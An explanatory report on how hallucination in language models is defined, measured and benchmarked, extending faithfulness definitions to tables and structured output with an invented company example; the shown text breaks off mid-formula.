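# Definitions of hallucination in language models and their extension to tables, databases and other non-text outputs

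## What the word means and what counts as structured data

In artificial intelligence, "hallucination" usually means output that seems sound but is wrong or unfounded, such as when a chatbot cites a court case that never took place or a summary contains a figure that is missing from the document. The term is mostly applied to large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and can produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one. Researchers developed most definitions of hallucination by studying prose. But people also use these models to fill in spreadsheets, write database entries and extract records from contracts or medical notes. In that output, a wrong value appears in a cell, with no surrounding sentence to make a reader suspicious. Applying the definitions to such output requires care with the word "hallucination", whose meaning has changed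 more than once, and a few terms from database practice.

### From psychiatry to chatbots

The word "hallucination" comes from medicine. *Hallucinations and related concepts* (Telles-Correia, Moreira and Gonçalves, 2015) credits the French psychiatrist Jean-Étienne Esquirol with bringing it into psychiatry in the early nineteenth century. Until then physicians spoke of "visions", which suited only sight, and Esquirol wanted one word for all the senses. He defined a person who hallucinates as having "a thorough conviction of the perception of a sensation" when no external object has reached the senses. In an illusion, a real object exists but the senses distort it.

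In computer vision, "hallucination" was used in a positive sense. Eric Mjolsness used the word in a doctoral thesis in 1986, and Baker and Kanade (2000), in *Hallucinating Faces*, applied it to a method designed to invent detail when enlarging small pictures of faces. Their program learned from frontal photographs how brightness typically changes across a face, then used this to raise the resolution four to eight times in each dimension, giving 16 to 64 times as many pixels. "The additional pixels are, in effect, hallucinated", they wrote.

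*AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) traces how the word's tone changed. Researchers in image captioning and object detection began to use it for objects that a system reported but the picture did not contain. Around 2017, Koehn and Knowles made the same complaint about text, describing machine translations that were fluent but unrelated to the input sentence. By 2020 the word was common in work on automatic summaries, where it meant content unfaithful to the document. That work also distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts.

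Early work on hallucination included structured data, but as input. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji et al., 2022) has a section on "data-to-text" systems, which turn records into sentences, alongside sections on summarisation, dialogue and translation. In data-to-text work, the generated sentence is checked against the table, whereas a table that a model fills in from a document has to be checked against that document.

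In all these text tasks the model is given a source, but someone who asks a chatbot like ChatGPT a question usually supplies none, so the answer can only be checked against facts about the world. Maleki and colleagues found hardly any definitions of hallucination outside computer science before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. After the launch, people in medicine, law and education needed the word too. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) gives the current main sense as fabricated, unverifiable or incorrect text, which covers much more than translations unconnected to their source text.

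### Rival names

Some of the sharpest objections to the word have come from psychiatry. Søren Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo called it imprecise and potentially stigmatising in a 2023 editorial, which the Center for Humanities Computing summarises in *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*. They argued that a model cannot misperceive because it has no senses, and that the metaphor ties a software defect to a symptom of schizophrenia. They prefer specific labels such as "non sequitur" or "hasty generalization".

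"Confabulation" is a more popular candidate. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, describe a hallucination as perceiving something that is not there and a confabulation as filling a gap in memory with an invented story. Confabulation looks closer to what a model does when it supplies a missing date. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that a more exact metaphor would help researchers and the public understand these systems.

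The replacement term, "confabulation", also has two technical senses. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* reports that Farquhar and colleagues use it for an answer that is both incorrect and arbitrary, meaning that it changes for irrelevant reasons, such as a random seed, when the input stays the same. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for confident errors that no rephrasing, change of instruction or change of sampling settings corrects. If a factory opened in 2011 and a model answers 2014 every time, however the question is phrased, that answer is a confabulation only in Kim's sense. If the answers are instead 2014, 2009, 2011 and 2016, the wrong ones are confabulations only in Farquhar's sense. Kim and colleagues call this second case a "semantic illusion" because the correct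 year appears once. From here on, this report uses "confabulation" in Farquhar's sense.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, reject both "lying" and "hallucinating" in favor of "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defines as speech produced without concern for truth. Soft bullshit requires only that lack of concern, while hard bullshit also requires an attempt to deceive the audience about the speaker's aims. They argue that language models produce at least the soft kind. The term does little to help someone check a table, because the same indifference to truth would lie behind both the correct and the wrong cells.

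### How researchers use the word

Maleki and colleagues tried to find out whether the field had a definition of AI hallucination. They searched fourteen databases, including PubMed, Scopus, IEEE Xplore and Google Scholar, for papers from January 2013 to the start of October 2023. They screened the 3,753 resulting records by hand, excluding other senses of the word, such as face hallucination and hearing voices. They kept 333 records that define AI hallucination, either in their own words or by citing an earlier paper. Of these, 88 concern academia, 82 concern health, and four concern translation, where the textual sense of the word began.

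The team found no consistent definition, and some definitions contradict one another. Even within machine translation, one paper defines hallucination as output that is "fluent but irrelevant", another as "fluent but inadequate", and a third as "abnormal and unrelated". An inadequate translation may still be about the right subject, so counts of inadequate and irrelevant output will not match. The collected definitions are better evidence than the summaries of each field, which the team had ChatGPT 3.5 extract. Coverage is also uneven, since about half of the databases are biomedical and the team cut some 17,000 Google Scholar hits to 89 by searching for exact phrases. Still, including the missing papers would not make the existing definitions agree.

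Venkit and colleagues (2024) studied a narrower field, natural language processing. They audited 103 publications for their use of the term "hallucination" and surveyed 171 practitioners. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026), they documented drifting definitions and a gap between how researchers define hallucination and how the people affected by it experience it.

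Most definitions of hallucination concern only errors, but a questionnaire that Müller and colleagues tested on 193 people without professional AI experience suggests that users mind an answer they cannot trace at least as much as one they believe to be wrong. After a session designed to provoke errors, participants rated the chatbots' answers on a scale from −1 to +1, giving them 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for ease of verifying sources and 0.09 for presentation that does not mislead. These ratings are impressions, and nobody checked the answers.

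This disagreement also affects how researchers measure hallucination. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò et al., 2025) examined 64 evaluations, published between 2019 and 2024, in which human judges looked for hallucinations. In most, the judges compared the output with its source. Only seven papers used outside knowledge, eleven did not make clear what the judges had compared the output with, and five gave no definition of hallucination. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that 35% restrict the term to confident or plausible errors. They also surveyed 24 first authors, of whom 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from openly expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

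Recent surveys have not settled the definition of hallucination. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) includes factual error, logical contradiction and fabrication without reliable grounding in a single definition. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless readers know what the evaluators compared the output with and by what criteria.

### Claims, sources and references

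An example makes the vocabulary easier to fix. Take an invented company, Corvo, and a short text about it:

> Corvo's Lisbon plant opened in 2019 and employs 240 people. Its Porto plant opened in 2021 and employs 110.

A user gives this text to a language model and asks it to fill two tables for Corvo, with these columns:

- Company(company_id, name, total_staff)
- Plant(plant_id, city, opened, staff, manager, company_id)

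The text is the source, the material the user supplies with the request. A reference is whatever someone judges the output against, such as the source, a payroll file, the actual factory in Porto, or a rule that totals must add up. A claim is the smallest part of the output that someone can judge true, false or unknown, such as "the Porto plant employs 110 people".

Splitting prose into claims takes judgement, whereas a table's grid already largely separates them. This report usually treats one cell as one claim, read together with the key of its row and the name of its column. For example, 110 in the "staff" column of the row for plant P2 is the claim that P2 employs 110 people. The convention is imperfect. The model has to make up the label "P2" because the source contains no identifiers, and a checker needs the city in the same row to know which plant it stands for. A row also implies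 that the plant exists, in addition to the claims in its cells.

### Tables and their rules

A schema describes which tables, columns or fields may appear and what type of value each takes. The two column lists above become a schema once they specify that "opened" and "staff" hold whole numbers and "city" holds text. Output is schema-valid if its form matches the schema, even if its values are false. An entry that gives a Porto plant 9,000 employees is valid even if that number is wrong, but "about a hundred" is invalid because "staff" must hold a whole number.

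A key is a column whose value identifies a single row, so no two plants may share the plant_id P1. A foreign key is a value in one table that must match the key of an existing row in another. If a row in Plant has the company_id C1, then Company must contain a row with the key C1. A functional dependency is a rule that the value in one column determines the value in another. If Plant had a "country" column and a rule that city determines country, the table could not put Lisbon in Portugal in one row and in Spain in another.

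In database design, an integrity constraint is any rule that the data must satisfy. Examples include the rules about keys and dependencies, and arithmetic rules such as the requirement that Corvo's total_staff equal the sum of the staff at its plants. Database software routinely checks keys and foreign keys, but a total that spans two tables usually needs a custom check.

A null is an empty cell. In the "manager" column, it may mean that the plant has a manager whose name nobody knows, that the post does not exist, or that the source does not mention a manager. Only the last is certain for Corvo. Missing rows are similarly ambiguous. Under the closed-world assumption, whatever a database does not record is false, so a Plant table without a Madrid row implies that there is no Madrid plant, whereas under the open-world assumption there may still be one.

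Tables are only one form of structured output, the general name for output in a fixed form that software reads. JSON is a text format of named fields and values that programs exchange:

`{"city": "Porto", "opened": 2021, "staff": 110}`

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Lisbon plant, opened in, 2019). A query is a request to a database in a formal language:

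`SELECT city FROM Plant WHERE staff > 200`

This query returns Lisbon when run on the correct Corvo data. The JSON record and the triple contain factual claims, so each can be true or false. The query contains no claim about Corvo, but it can still name a nonexistent column or fetch something other than what the user wanted.

### The Corvo tables

The request to the model includes three rules: keys must be unique, every company_id in Plant must exist in Company, and total_staff must equal the summed staff of the company's plants. The correct output follows.

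Company (correct)

| company_id | name | total_staff |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Corvo | 350 |

Plant (correct)

| plant_id | city | opened | staff | manager | company_id |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Lisbon | 2019 | 240 | null | C1 |
| P2 | Porto | 2021 | 110 | null | C1 |

The figure 350 does not appear in the source, but it follows from the source and the third rule, since 240 + 110 = 350. Without that rule the cell would be doubtful, because Corvo might also employ people at a head office. The two nulls are correct because the source contains no manager's name.

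Now suppose that the model returns this instead.

Company (faulty)

| company_id | name | total_staff |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Corvo | 350 |

Plant (faulty)

| plant_id | city | opened | staff | manager | company_id |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Lisbon | 2019 | 240 | Ana Reis | C1 |
| P2 | Porto | 2021 | 130 | null | C1 |
| P3 | Madrid | 2015 | 90 | null | C9 |

The output is schema-valid, meaning every column is present, every value has the right type, and the keys are unique. A program that checked only the form would load the tables without an error.

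They look much worse when compared with the source and the rules. The Lisbon plant has a manager, Ana Reis, who does not appear in the source. Porto has 130 employees instead of the 110 given in the source. This raises the total for Corvo's plants to 370, which conflicts with the correct figure of 350 in Company. The Madrid plant, its opening year and its 90 staff have no basis in the source. Its company_id, C9, matches no row in Company, and the user had asked about Corvo, which is C1.

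Some of these faults are visible in the tables alone, and others only when the tables are compared with the text. A repair can also hide a fault. Changing total_staff to 370 would make the sum come out right but add another wrong number to the output.

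## Text that departs from its source

Under the definition in this section, a hallucination is output that departs from the material supplied with the request. The faulty Corvo table, for example, gives the Porto plant 130 employees, but the source gives 110, so a reader can spot the error without knowing anything about Porto. Researchers developed this definition mainly by studying automatic summaries and programs that turn records into sentences.

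### Unsupported words

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines a hallucination in a summary as a span of one or more words that the source document does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document count as supported. The definition does not measure quality, so a dull summary that leaves out the main point can still be completely faithful.

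"On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization" (Maynez et al., 2020) divides hallucinations by where their material comes from. Intrinsic hallucinations misuse material from the source document, while extrinsic ones add material that is not in it. One example uses a BBC article reporting that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. A system summarised it with the phrase "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This is an intrinsic hallucination because the article mentions Khan, London and the office of mayor, but not that Khan had held the office. Another system wrote "Nigel Goldsmith", which is extrinsic because no Nigel appears in the article.

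The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* also uses the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but distinguishes them by whether the output contradicts the source. If the source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary dates it to 2021, the error is intrinsic. If the source discusses COVID-19 vaccine trials in general and the summary adds that China has started some, the addition is extrinsic.

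The two definitions usually agree, but they differ on the sentence "Corvo's Porto plant opened with 110 employees". The source gives 110 as the current figure and gives no figure for opening day. Under Maynez and colleagues' definition, the sentence is intrinsic because it recombines material from the source, but under the survey's it is extrinsic because nothing in the source contradicts it. The survey's definition is more common, and this report uses it from here on.

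Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, prefer the term "input-conflicting hallucination", which they also apply to output that the input doesn't support but doesn't contradict. In one of their examples, a summary conflicts with its source by changing a friend's name from Hill to Lucas. In another, they gave a Llama model several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple Jobs's mentor had returned to in Japan. The model named Eihei-ji, an answer the paragraphs neither mention nor contradict.

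### Why a true statement can count

A summary of the Corvo text that says Ana Reis manages the company's Lisbon plant is unfaithful even if she does manage it, because the text names no manager. If the text had misprinted Porto's headcount, a faithful summary would repeat the misprint.

To measure how often unsupported content is true, Maynez and colleagues took 500 BBC articles and collected five one-sentence summaries of each, four from summarising systems of the time and one by BBC journalists. Three trained annotators marked the unsupported words in every summary. If only words marked by all three are counted, between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries contained a hallucination, as did 77% of the journalists' summaries. A BBC summary sentence introduces its article and often includes a fact that the article does not repeat, so systems trained on these articles and summaries learn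 to add facts too.

The annotators then checked the systems' unfaithful summaries against Wikipedia and Google. For the best system, 73.1% of summaries were unfaithful, and roughly one in nine of those were true (7.8% of all summaries). A rule against all additions therefore excluded few true statements in 2020, since most additions were false. Current models contain far more factual knowledge, so the rule probably now excludes more true statements. But someone checking a summary only against its document still can't tell a true addition from a false one.

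Maynez and colleagues accept additions to a summary if they improve it and are true given the document and relevant background knowledge. According to the survey, tolerance for departures from the source depends on the task. It is very low for summaries and for sentences generated from data, and higher for open conversation, where a reply that kept to the supplied material would be dull.

### Entailment in both directions

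"Support" and "contradict" are terms from logic, and *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) uses logic to sort the possible cases. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Van Deemter starts with a program that has to express all of its input in a sentence. The input is three facts about a place called x: it is a restaurant, its food is Italian and its price is low.

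The first test checks whether the input entails the output. If it does not, the output has added or changed something. The second checks whether the output entails the input, since an output that does not has lost something. If neither entails the other, a third test checks whether the input entails the negation of the output, which would mean the two contradict each other.

| Class | Input entails output | Output entails input | Example |
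|---|---|---|---|
| 0, well matched | yes | yes | x is an affordable Italian restaurant |
| 1a, too weak | yes | no | x is an Italian restaurant |
| 1b, tautologous | yes | no | x is Italian or not |
| 2a, too strong | no | yes | x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant |
| 2b, self-contradictory | no | yes | x is a veggie steak restaurant |
| 3a, independent | no | no | x is a veggie restaurant |
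| 3b, contradicts the input | no | no | x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant |

Classes 1b and 2b exist because of two conventions of classical logic. A tautology, a statement that cannot be false, follows from everything, so "x is Italian or not" passes the first test while conveying nothing. And everything follows from a contradiction, so "x is a veggie steak restaurant" entails the whole input, absurd as it is. Without the subclasses these outputs would sit alongside ordinary omissions and additions. (Self-contradiction is also a definition of hallucination in its own right, with its own section below.)

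Van Deemter built these classes because three earlier schemes classify the same sentences differently. Dušek and Kasner (2020) used only the first two tests, calling a failure of the first "hallucination" and a failure of the second "omission". Ji and colleagues' survey includes the intrinsic and extrinsic types but has no category for omission. Thomson and Reiter (2020) sorted errors by what is wrong in the text, such as a number, a name, another word, a misleading context or a statement that nobody can check.

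| Output | Dušek and Kasner | Ji and colleagues | Thomson and Reiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| x is an Italian restaurant | omission | no error | no error |
| x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant | hallucination | extrinsic | wrong word |
| x is a veggie restaurant | hallucination and omission | extrinsic | wrong word |
| x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant | hallucination and omission | intrinsic | no category |

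Dušek and Kasner's scheme treats the last two sentences alike, although the veggie restaurant may exist and the Norwegian one contradicts the input. Ji's scheme treats the middle two alike, although only one of them omits the cuisine and the price. Thomson and Reiter's scheme is hard to apply at all. Van Deemter concedes that "veggie" could equally be classed as uncheckable and "Norwegian" as a wrong name.

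The logical version is also incomplete. "Norwegian" contradicts "Italian" only if a restaurant has a single cuisine, and the input doesn't rule out a restaurant that serves both. That assumption has to be added. In a database, it would be a functional dependency, with the restaurant determining the food. The classes also don't account for quantity, so "x is a Norwegian restaurant" falls into 3b with the longer version even though it also leaves out the price. "The cat is on the mat" falls into 3a with the veggie restaurant because classical entailment doesn't take subject matter into account.

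Only the first test applies fully to summaries. A summary is supposed to leave things out, so "Corvo has plants in Lisbon and Porto" is a good summary of the Corvo text even though it is in class 1a. To apply the second test, somebody would have to decide which facts are important and check that the summary includes them. The second test applies much better when a model fills in a table, since the columns fix in advance what the output should contain.

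### Where the definition strains

Much of what people write follows from a source only with high probability, or only with outside knowledge. In *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, Reiter asks whether statements in a medical summary that are likely but not guaranteed to be true are hallucinations. A reader's comment under the article gives a good test. A summary may call a patient insulin-dependent if the notes record type 1 diabetes, but if they record type 2, the notes must also mention the dependency. Distinguishing these cases requires medical knowledge.

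The natural reply is to test whether the source and a stated body of background knowledge together entail the output. This is close to what Maynez and colleagues had in mind. In the Corvo tables, the summing rule serves as the background knowledge for the total of 350. The test doesn't settle cases where the output is only probable, because those need a threshold and reasonable people may choose different ones.

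Vague words are also hard to test, because it can be unclear whether they apply. For example, a temperature above 22°C in the input may or may not mean that the day is warm. Van Deemter doubts that current entailment software can handle such questions. Reiter's examples show that people struggle too. It is unclear whether a tourist attraction 10 kilometres away is "close". Readers of a basketball report disagreed about a claim concerning one team's "frontcourt", because some took the word to mean three players and others two. One remedy is to define the word before judging. Another is to give annotators labels between faithful and unfaithful, such as "questionable" and "benign" in FaithBench, a collection of labelled summaries.

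Sentences that are true but misleading pose a more serious difficulty. Reiter quotes a report on a basketball game: "Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies. Isaiah Thomas added 15 pts". Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. Each sentence alone follows from the game's statistics, yet most readers will conclude that Thomas played for the Grizzlies. Van Deemter gives a similar example from work on the logic of lying: a man boasts of a permanent job at a company without mentioning that the company is nearly bankrupt. An omission can also mislead by itself, since people who hear a weather forecast that doesn't mention a hurricane assume that none is coming.

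Reiter would count anything that leads the reader to a false belief as a hallucination, whether or not it is literally true. Van Deemter would keep the entailment test but apply it to what a sentence conveys in context. This also allows harmless figures of speech, so a forecast of "wall-to-wall sunshine" can be faithful even though the data mention no walls. Under both proposals the Thomas sentence is a hallucination, but that judgement depends on who the reader is assumed to be, since a basketball fan who knows the teams would not be misled. Van Deemter expects annotators to disagree considerably on such judgements and knows of no entailment software that could make them.

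Reiter's objection about severity is easier to meet. A consultation summary that wrongly reports the patient as vomiting could change the treatment, whereas the same mistake about the patient's wife probably would not. A system that makes more errors may therefore be better if fewer of them are harmful. This is a good argument against ranking systems by error count alone, but it doesn't require a new definition. Annotators can first decide whether a claim is faithful and then grade the harm, much as translation evaluators already label errors major, minor or neutral. The misleading sentences are a stronger objection to a yes-or-no label based on literal entailment.

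### How detectors work

Traditional automatic scores for summaries count the words a summary shares with one written by a person, which is a poor measure of faithfulness. In the 2020 experiment, the best of these scores had a rank correlation of 0.197 with the annotators' judgements, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

An entailment classifier did better, at 0.431. Such a classifier estimates whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The last two outcomes roughly correspond to intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. Swapping the two texts checks for omissions instead. Maynez and colleagues trained their classifier on pairs of single sentences but applied it to whole articles, which probably made it less accurate. It classified 20% of the journalists' summaries as contradicting their articles, while the annotators found intrinsic hallucinations in only 7.4%.

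A system can also get a perfect entailment score by copying out the document's first sentence. Developers have a reason to favor copying, because *FEQA* (2020) found that factual errors become more frequent as summaries copy less and rephrase more. Maynez and colleagues therefore recommend pairing an entailment score with one that rewards useful content.

In question-answering checks, software generates questions from the summary, answers them from both the summary and the source, and compares the answers. In the same experiment, this method's correlation with human judgement was 0.044, which is close to zero. In one failure that helps explain the low correlation, a system had written that a coal mine collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The software generated a question about the type of mine that had collapsed, found the answer "coal" in both texts and passed the sentence.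 Even with better language models, a question can miss the faulty part of a claim.

In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained open-weight language models to classify an error into one of eleven types, mark the faulty words and write a correction. The types include omission, in tasks that call for a complete account of the input. For training data, the researchers had GPT-4o insert errors into about 90,000 correct outputs. On 2,248 test examples, their larger model distinguished hallucinated outputs from sound ones with 89% accuracy. In marking the faulty words, it scored 76 out of 100 on F1, a measure that falls when a detector marks sound words or misses faulty ones. GPT-4o had also inserted most of the test errors, although the researchers checked and edited them, so the errors that models make unprompted may be harder to find.

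The remaining approach is to give a general-purpose language model the source and the output and ask whether the output is faithful to the source. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) improved on this with FaithJudge. Before the model judges a new summary, it is shown errors that people have already labelled in other models' summaries of the same article. This brought its verdicts notably closer to human ones than those of existing automatic methods. However, people must first label several outputs for every article, which is practical for a fixed benchmark but not for a company checking new documents every day.

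Detectors can miss most hallucinated answers. RAGTruth is a collection of answers that models wrote from supplied documents, with the unsupported words marked by hand. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++* lists results from March 2026 on a later variant, RAGTruth++. A detector from the company Vectara raised no false alarms but caught only 26.9% of the hallucinated answers. SelfCheckGPT, which compares several answers to the same question, caught 14.3%. The best entry, RT4CHART, caught 71.8%, and about one in six of its alarms was false.

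### Benchmarks of grounded text

Vectara, which sells document-search software and hallucination detection, has run a public hallucination leaderboard since 2023. As the top models' scores converged, it launched a harder version in late 2025, with more than 7,700 unpublished articles instead of 1,000. The articles cover fields such as law, medicine and finance, and some are as long as 32,000 tokens (word fragments). Vectara asks each model to summarise every article in at most a fifth of its length. Its detector, HHEM, then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. Refusals do not count against a model, but Vectara publishes the share of articles that each model summarised.

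At the launch, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a much more capable model, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all exceeded 10%. All of these models now have successors. Vectara's instructions may partly explain why more capable models had higher rates. They tell models to use only the passage and add "Do not infer", so a summary stating that Corvo's two plants employ 350 people between them would break the rules, although Maynez and colleagues would accept it. One guess is that models trained to reason at length infer more.

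The larger worry is that the detector, HHEM, may miss errors. If it missed the same share of errors here as Vectara's entry did on RAGTruth++, the true rates would be nearly four times the published ones. The ranking would hold only if HHEM missed errors equally often for every model. Vectara's own researchers, Tamber and colleagues, built FaithJudge after observing the limits of existing detectors. They now use it for a second leaderboard that covers summaries, question answering and writing from data.

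Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark tests long answers to questions about a document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports that people wrote the requests, that the documents run to as many as 32,000 tokens, and that a standing instruction tells the model not to use outside knowledge. The writers avoided requests that need expert knowledge, mathematics or logical reasoning, so the problem of inference largely doesn't arise. Language models judge the answers. For the first version, Google DeepMind (2024) used three judges from rival companies, in case a judge favoured answers from its own family of models. An answer has to deal fully with the request as well as stay within the document, so a low score can reflect incomplete answers as well as hallucination.

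The second version, of December 2025, used the same requests with new judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, ahead of GPT-5 with 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0%. In March 2026 the newsletter writer Doroshenko reported GPT-5.2 in first place with 76.17%. Faithfulness and factuality did not improve together in the two Gemini models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on questions that models had to answer from memory, against 63.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it did worse at keeping to a document.

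FaithBench tests detectors and contains only difficult cases, so it cannot be used to estimate how often models hallucinate in ordinary use. Researchers also tend to drop its intermediate labels. Xu and colleagues, for example, reduced the task to yes or no when they tried their detector on it.

GPT-5 has results on three of these faithfulness tests, including a smaller one by the University of Hong Kong (HKU). On the HKU test, its "thinking" version scored a perfect 100 for faithfulness and 72 for factuality. Every faithfulness score in HKU's results table is a multiple of four, which suggests that the test had few items. On Vectara's leaderboard, more than a tenth of GPT-5's summaries counted as hallucinated, and on FACTS Grounding about three in ten of its answers failed. The tests use different documents, instructions and judges, so their scores cannot be converted into one another.

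## Records and tables that depart from their source

The test of faithfulness is the same for a table as for a paragraph, but how to apply it depends on whether the table is the model's input, its output, or both. A model may describe a table in words, fill in a table from a text, or restate one set of records as another, as when a travel assistant turns flight search results into a list for the customer.

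### Claims, omissions and empty cells

| Task | Claim | Omission | Null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a table in text | a statement in the prose | a cell that the request wanted described | the table gives no value, so the text should not supply one |
| Filling a table or JSON record from text | a cell, with its row's key and column name | a value or row that the text supports and the output lacks | the text gives no value |
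| Restating records | a cell, and the choice of rows | a dropped row or field | the original record was empty here too |

Nulls are easy to get wrong, both when describing a table and when filling one in. If a model describes the correct Corvo tables and writes "The Lisbon plant has no manager", it has turned "not stated" into a fact about the plant, which is an extrinsic hallucination. If the Corvo text named a manager and the model left the cell empty, that would be an omission. It would also be a false claim about the source if the schema defines null as "not stated".

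In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) distinguish between fields that hold a value, fields that hold an explicit null, and fields that are absent from the output. They count an omission when the reference has a value but the field is absent, which loses true information. They count a hallucination when the reference has a null but the model supplies a value, which adds false information.

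A restated list also implies that it is complete, a claim that no single cell contains. A customer who asks for afternoon flights will conclude that any flight missing from the answer does not exist (the closed-world assumption).

### Describing a table in words

Researchers have usually scored descriptions of tables by comparing them with a reference text about the same table. This comparison can mislead when the reference text departs from the table. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) reports on WikiBio, a dataset that pairs the fact boxes of Wikipedia biographies with opening sentences. In 62% of cases, the sentence contained information missing from the box.

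One box describes Michael Dahlquist, a drummer born in Seattle, Washington. The reference sentence adds a band, Silkworm, that is not in the box. The researchers wrote three possible outputs and scored them with their own metric, PARENT, and with BLEU and ROUGE, two standard measures of word overlap with the reference.

| Output describes Dahlquist as | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
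| a drummer | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| a drummer from Seattle, Washington | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

BLEU puts the invented band first, and ROUGE puts the most informative correct sentence last. PARENT gets the order right because it compares the output with the table as well as with the reference text. It splits the output into runs of one to four words and computes a precision for each length:

`precision = Σ count(g) · [r(g) + (1 − r(g)) · w(g)] / Σ count(g)`

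Here g is a run of words, count(g) is how often it occurs in the output, r(g) is the share of those occurrences that the reference text matches, and w(g) estimates the probability that the table supports g. The simplest estimate is the share of g's words that occur anywhere in the table. "Washington" therefore gets full credit although the reference lacks it, and "California" gets none. PARENT takes the geometric mean of the four precisions.

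PARENT also computes two recalls. One measures how much of the reference text the output reproduces, with each run weighted by w(g), so an output loses little for leaving out "Silkworm". The other measures how much of each table value appears in the output. PARENT combines the two in a weighted geometric mean, so a system cannot score well by copying the table's values without forming sentences, and then combines the result with precision to give the final score. Across 1,100 WikiBio tables and 16 systems, PARENT followed human preferences more closely than the older metrics. The raters were told to treat anything absent from the table as a fault, even if it was true.

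The simple estimate of w(g) can give credit for a value from the wrong row, which matters for larger tables. If a model describes the Corvo tables with "The Porto plant employs 240 people", the figure 240 earns full credit because it occurs in the Lisbon row. Only recall falls, and only slightly, because 110 is missing.

Measuring recall also requires knowing what the description was supposed to cover. If a user asks about Porto, for example, the description does not need to mention Lisbon. *ToTTo* (2020), a dataset in which certain cells of each table are highlighted for description, uses a version of PARENT that rewards coverage of those cells only.

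More recent evaluations check whole statements. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026) still divides errors into intrinsic and extrinsic, with the table as the source, and scores the text with an entailment classifier. *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026) translates each generated statement into a short Python program and runs it on the table. Such a program would look up the staff figure in the Porto row, find 110 and reject a statement that gives 240. This check can still fail if the program misrepresents the statement.

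In *StructText*, Kashyap, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had language models write a passage about each row of existing tables, producing 71,539 examples from 49 datasets. Their scoring guide also counts additions as hallucinations even when they are true. Numbers may differ from the table by 0.1% to allow for rounding, which is sensible for most figures but would allow an error of about $265 million in Apple's revenue of $265,595,000,000. The models mostly kept to the data and preserved numbers and dates. However, software had trouble extracting the facts from the passages, so a program cannot necessarily rebuild a table from a faithful description. *Structure-BiEval* (2026) tests models by converting data to a description and back, then scoring structure and content separately. A poor score may come from errors in either conversion.

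### Scoring the Corvo tables

The faulty Corvo output in the first section came from the opposite task, filling tables from text. The correct tables have 15 cells, three in Company and twelve in Plant. The output is schema-valid and matches 13 of those cells (87%), all except the staff figure for Porto and the manager for Lisbon. One of its three plant rows, Madrid, is not in the correct tables.

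By the definitions used for text, the figure of 130 for Porto is an intrinsic hallucination and Ana Reis is an extrinsic one. The Madrid plant is also extrinsic, unless the reader takes the source to list all of Corvo's plants, in which case the row contradicts the source. ExtractBench would instead class 130 as an accuracy error and reserve "hallucination" for values with no basis in the source.

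The 87% figure overstates the output's accuracy because it counts only cells in the reference, which leaves out the six cells of the Madrid row. Of the 21 cells the model wrote, 13 are right, or 62%. Five of the 15 reference cells are identifiers, such as P1 and C1, which the model had to make up. Using "LIS" and "OPO" for the two plants would not have been an error, so a fair comparison matches rows by city and checks only that the identifiers are used consistently. Without the identifiers, 8 of the 10 remaining reference cells match.

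Checking the total of 350 means checking a calculation, which belongs with faulty reasoning and the FAITH benchmark further on.

### The right value in the wrong row

Often nobody has a correct table to compare with. Mehrotra, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *TEN*, propose a hallucination rate that needs only the input. Their system rebuilds tables that have lost their rows and columns, for instance when someone copies a table out of a PDF. The rate is the average share of each cell that string matching cannot find in the input:

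`hallucination rate = (1/R) Σᵢ [ (1/Cᵢ) Σⱼ (1 − coverageᵢⱼ) ]`

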